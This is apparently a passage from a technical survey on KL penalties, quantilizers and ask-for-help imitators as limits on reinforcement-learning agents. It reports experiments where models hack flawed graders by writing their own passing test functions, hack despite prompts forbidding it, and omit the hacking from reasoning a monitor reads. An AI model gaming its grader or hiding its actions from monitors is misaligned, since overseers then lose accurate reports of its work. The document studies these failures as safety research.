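As in Lim and colleagues' method, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer) · e^(reward/β). Suppose the base model produces an exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit earns one unit more reward than every other answer. The best policy then uses the exploit 0.015 percent of the time with β = 0.2, 2.2 percent with β = 0.1, and 99.8 percent with β = 0.05. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

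### What a budget of k nats allows

Now suppose we know that the agent's total divergence from the base model is at most k nats per episode, where an episode is one complete run or conversation. Take an event that has probability q under the base model and p under the agent. Sorting all outcomes into "event" and "no event" can't increase the KL divergence, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ k.

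The left side equals p ln(1/q), plus (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)), plus p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The second of these terms is never negative, and the last is never below −ln 2, its value at p = ½. It follows that

p ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

| Probability under the base model | Limit with k = 1 | Limit with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 25% | 100% |
| One in a million | 12% | 77% |
| One in a trillion | 6% | 39% |

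An agent can nearly reach these limits by making the event more likely and otherwise behaving like the base model. It can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 9.5 percent with a budget of 1 nat and to 76 percent with 10. With 13.8 nats, it can cause the event every time. The bound guarantees that an event stays below 1 percent under a 10-nat budget only if its probability under the base model is about 10⁻⁴⁶⁴ or less.

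If the base model gives an event zero probability, so does any agent with a finite KL divergence from it. This is the penalty's most useful property for safety, but it doesn't rule out any text when the base model is a standard language model, because such a model gives every possible text a positive probability.

### Capping the probability ratio

A KL budget is weak because it limits an average, so the agent can use all of it on one event. Capping how much more likely any action may become, as Prinster and colleagues do, prevents this. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a method, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes.

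A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by estimated reward and then samples from the top 10 percent in proportion to their base probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this makes no action more than 1/0.1 = 10 times as likely as it was under the base policy. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy therefore has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An agent restricted only by a KL budget of 2.3 nats could cause the same event about 20 percent of the time.

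The cap also limits harm that the reward doesn't measure. If actions have hidden costs that are never negative, the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base policy's. Taylor proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this cost guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee fails if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. The demonstrator's hidden costs and benefits might then cancel out on average, while the quantilizer mostly picks the costly actions.

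In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on recorded human play in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. The quantilizers had higher true scores than agents trained to maximize the misleading reward, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one task. In a pinball game, the one task where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey's were networks trained to copy the highest-scoring runs.

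The per-step factors multiply over a run, as they do with Prinster and colleagues' cap, so six steps at a factor of 10 can turn a one-in-a-million sequence into a certainty. The cap is also relative to the base policy, so it helps only if the base policy rarely takes harmful actions.

### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

The base policy is usually an imitator, and an agent close to it may not be close to the demonstrator. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

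Suppose a driver never crosses the center line in some situation, and an imitator gives crossing it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence of the driver from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator looks excellent by the usual training measure. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the driver, because the agent sometimes crosses the line and the driver never does. If a reward-seeking agent were allowed to diverge from the imitator by about 6.9 nats, it could cross the line every time.

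Ordinary training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to actions the demonstrator takes, but only lightly for giving a little probability to actions the demonstrator never takes.

### The theorem on novel situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem can persist even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator predicts the demonstrator's actions by taking a weighted average over every computer program that might predict them. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs count for more, and programs that predict the log well gain weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

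Suppose an agent trained on a log of summer driving meets snow for the first time. For every program in the mixture, there is a longer one that makes the same predictions until it snows and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits of code, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions on the summer data, so that data can't change the ratio.

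Together, the longer programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, and an agent can adopt that policy at a total cost of at most

Δ ln 2 nats.

(The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.)

The extra code has to recognize the new event, compute the reward and search for a policy that reaches a chosen level of reward. Its length doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator is or how long the agent goes on acting. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the divergence from the imitator is at most 693 nats, which is less than 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens. The agent can copy the imitator until a suitable event happens, which adds nothing to the divergence.

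More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. After a million steps, reaching step ten million is still unprecedented and takes very little code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The largest budget that this argument doesn't rule out therefore grows just as slowly. The estimates of unseen behavior from a finite log measure how often the demonstrator would meet something new, but this agent needs only one new event.

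The theorem shows that an agent can get high reward while staying close to the imitator. This is dangerous only if high reward requires harmful behavior. Cohen and colleagues assume a setting where it does, for example because the agent could get the maximum reward permanently by taking control of how people assign it.

They also show why total variation distance would be a worse choice than KL divergence. Moving 1 percent of the probability adds the same distance whichever actions receive it, so a reward-maximizing agent moves it all to the actions with the highest reward, even if the demonstrator would never take them. This happens even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A total variation limit of 0.01 stops any event's probability from rising by more than one percentage point, but it doesn't rule out events that the demonstrator would never cause.

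### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 with Mixtral, an open-weight language model that was close to the best available when they chose it. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. After each reply, a small classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. The agent's network enforced a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

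With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent a reward of 0.5. Silence takes few tokens, so the agent could collect this reward many times. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence but couldn't always keep it up. In both cases, it used most of the budget early on, because once a conversation had a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them.

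Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11% against 89% | 4% against 96% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15% against 85% | 29% against 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% against 82% | 14% against 86% |

Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same limit on total divergence from the base model. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. The behavior was no closer to the base model's, even though the divergence per token had halved. They therefore advise developers to track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

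The experiment confirms that an agent can diverge from an imitator once to switch it to a simple behavior, then continue that behavior with almost no further divergence. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing policies require little divergence because they are simple to describe, since silence is simple regardless of its reward and just happens to score well with this classifier. The experiment also didn't involve an unprecedented event or serious harm. The researchers discarded one of the four agents allowed 10 nats of divergence because it earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe agents that had optimized successfully.

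### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator. They use a design from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, that treats disagreement among plausible models as a reason not to act. It works as follows:

1. Rank the candidate models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
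3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. Use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three models remain. They give braking probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, and coasting, the only alternative, probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability any model gives it, so it brakes with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.01. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.19.

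If the correct model is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Replacing the demonstrator's probability with the imitator's can then only increase ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), so an agent within k nats of this imitator is also within k nats of the demonstrator. The agent can therefore take only actions that the demonstrator might take. If the demonstrator has no chance of failing within the horizon, the agent has none either, even with random dynamics, because the demonstrator could have produced any run the agent can produce.

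The correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. To drop out, its share of the total weight would have to fall below α, which requires data that favor the other models by a factor of at least w/α. By Ville's inequality, the correct model generates such data with probability at most α/w. With w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, the guarantee holds with probability at least 99 percent.

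The designer has to include the correct model among the candidates and set α well below its weight, without knowing which model it is. A smaller α keeps more models, which means more disagreement and more questions. The theorem on questions says that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes forever, the expected total is at most

(number of actions) · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

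In a toy example from 2021, the imitator had about half a million candidate models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. It took over from a travel agent whose clients would quit if the restaurant recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is above 10⁵⁰. The method can work far better than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem is almost no use for predicting how soon an imitator will need less help.

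Nobody has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble could replace the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe could occur, since the ensemble might omit an important possibility. An agent held close to the demonstrator also gives up some of the performance that reinforcement learning could add.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

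*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the weighted set of models with an assumption about similarity, called local generalization. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's score is the product of these chances over all T steps. The agent never observes the chances. Under local generalization, using the mentor's action from a similar input lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

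This isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many sections and let the correct action in each section be independent of the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. With L = 1, each wrong guess adds an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025 percent, but about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with roughly a 0.001 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks a question goes to 0, its worst-case probability of catastrophe goes to 1.

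The result reverses if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and usually follows one of them. It asks for help at random times and whenever the current input is too far from every input where the mentor chose the proposed action. As T grows, the added probability of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help both go to zero.

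The added risk and the number of questions per step can both fall slowly. Over T steps, with inputs described by n numbers, the added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the total number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with n = 1 gives an added risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the added risk is 0.52 and there are about 720,000 questions.

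The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent meets. If the agent drives into an unviable state, the mentor would fail from there too, so the agent's later failure does not count against it. To use the result for a car, the designer would have to treat leaving the viability kernel as the catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues leave open how to extend their guarantee to agents whose actions permanently change their situation.

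Both methods also assume that help arrives before the next action. A car moving at 20 m/s with 5 m of margin can coast for only a quarter of a second while waiting for help.

### Do KL penalties limit reward hacking in practice?

Kwa and colleagues give the best theoretical case for the penalty. They treat the measured reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, both have light tails (extreme values are exponentially rare), and the true value has no upper limit. Then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

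The penalty fails if the errors have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Raising the chance of an error above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds at least about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.00015 nats to the KL divergence. With a light tail of e^(−t), raising that chance to 10⁻⁵ would add about 10 nats. When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. An adversarial search found a high-scoring text, but using it in 1 percent of answers would have added about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They caution that real errors probably aren't independent of the true value.

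A recent experiment shows both the benefit and the drawback of the penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full reward if the model defined its own test function and that function ran without an error. The table averages their results over four system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's question.

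| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| No penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked in about 54 percent of cases even when the prompt forbade it. The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement, although the differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues' alternative trains the model under one prompt and penalizes changes in its behavior under the default prompt. They suggest this works by making the model less likely to try the exploit during training, so the reward never reinforces it. If so, the method may offer little protection once a model has found an exploit.

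The UK AI Security Institute reported a less favorable result in March 2026. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) described several exploits to four open-weight models and told the models not to use them. With β at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, all four models learned to hack at most settings. In a wider test on one of the models, with β up to 0.1, weaker penalties led to faster learning of the exploits. The event bound suggests one reason why the penalty was less effective here. A model that has just read a description of an exploit is probably much more likely to produce it, so making it routine takes fewer nats. The penalties in the four-model runs were also weaker than the 0.05 that Zhao and colleagues used.

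In two comparisons, the more strongly penalized model was also more likely to hack without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning would miss more of the hacking. Golechha and colleagues treat this finding as tentative because it rests on few runs.

The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open-weight model families, dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards because it slows training and may not improve the results, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a learned model or an AI judge. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a flawed grader shows that rule-based rewards carry the same risk.

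Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing the size of the training gradient instead. They reason that many hacks sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change to the answer, such as its formatting, changes the score a lot. The penalty steers training toward flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate. In their experiments, it worked better than a KL penalty with learned reward models, rule-based mathematics rewards and AI judges. But their theory doesn't cover regions where the reward is flat and wrong. A test function that always passes may be one, because almost any version of it earns full reward.
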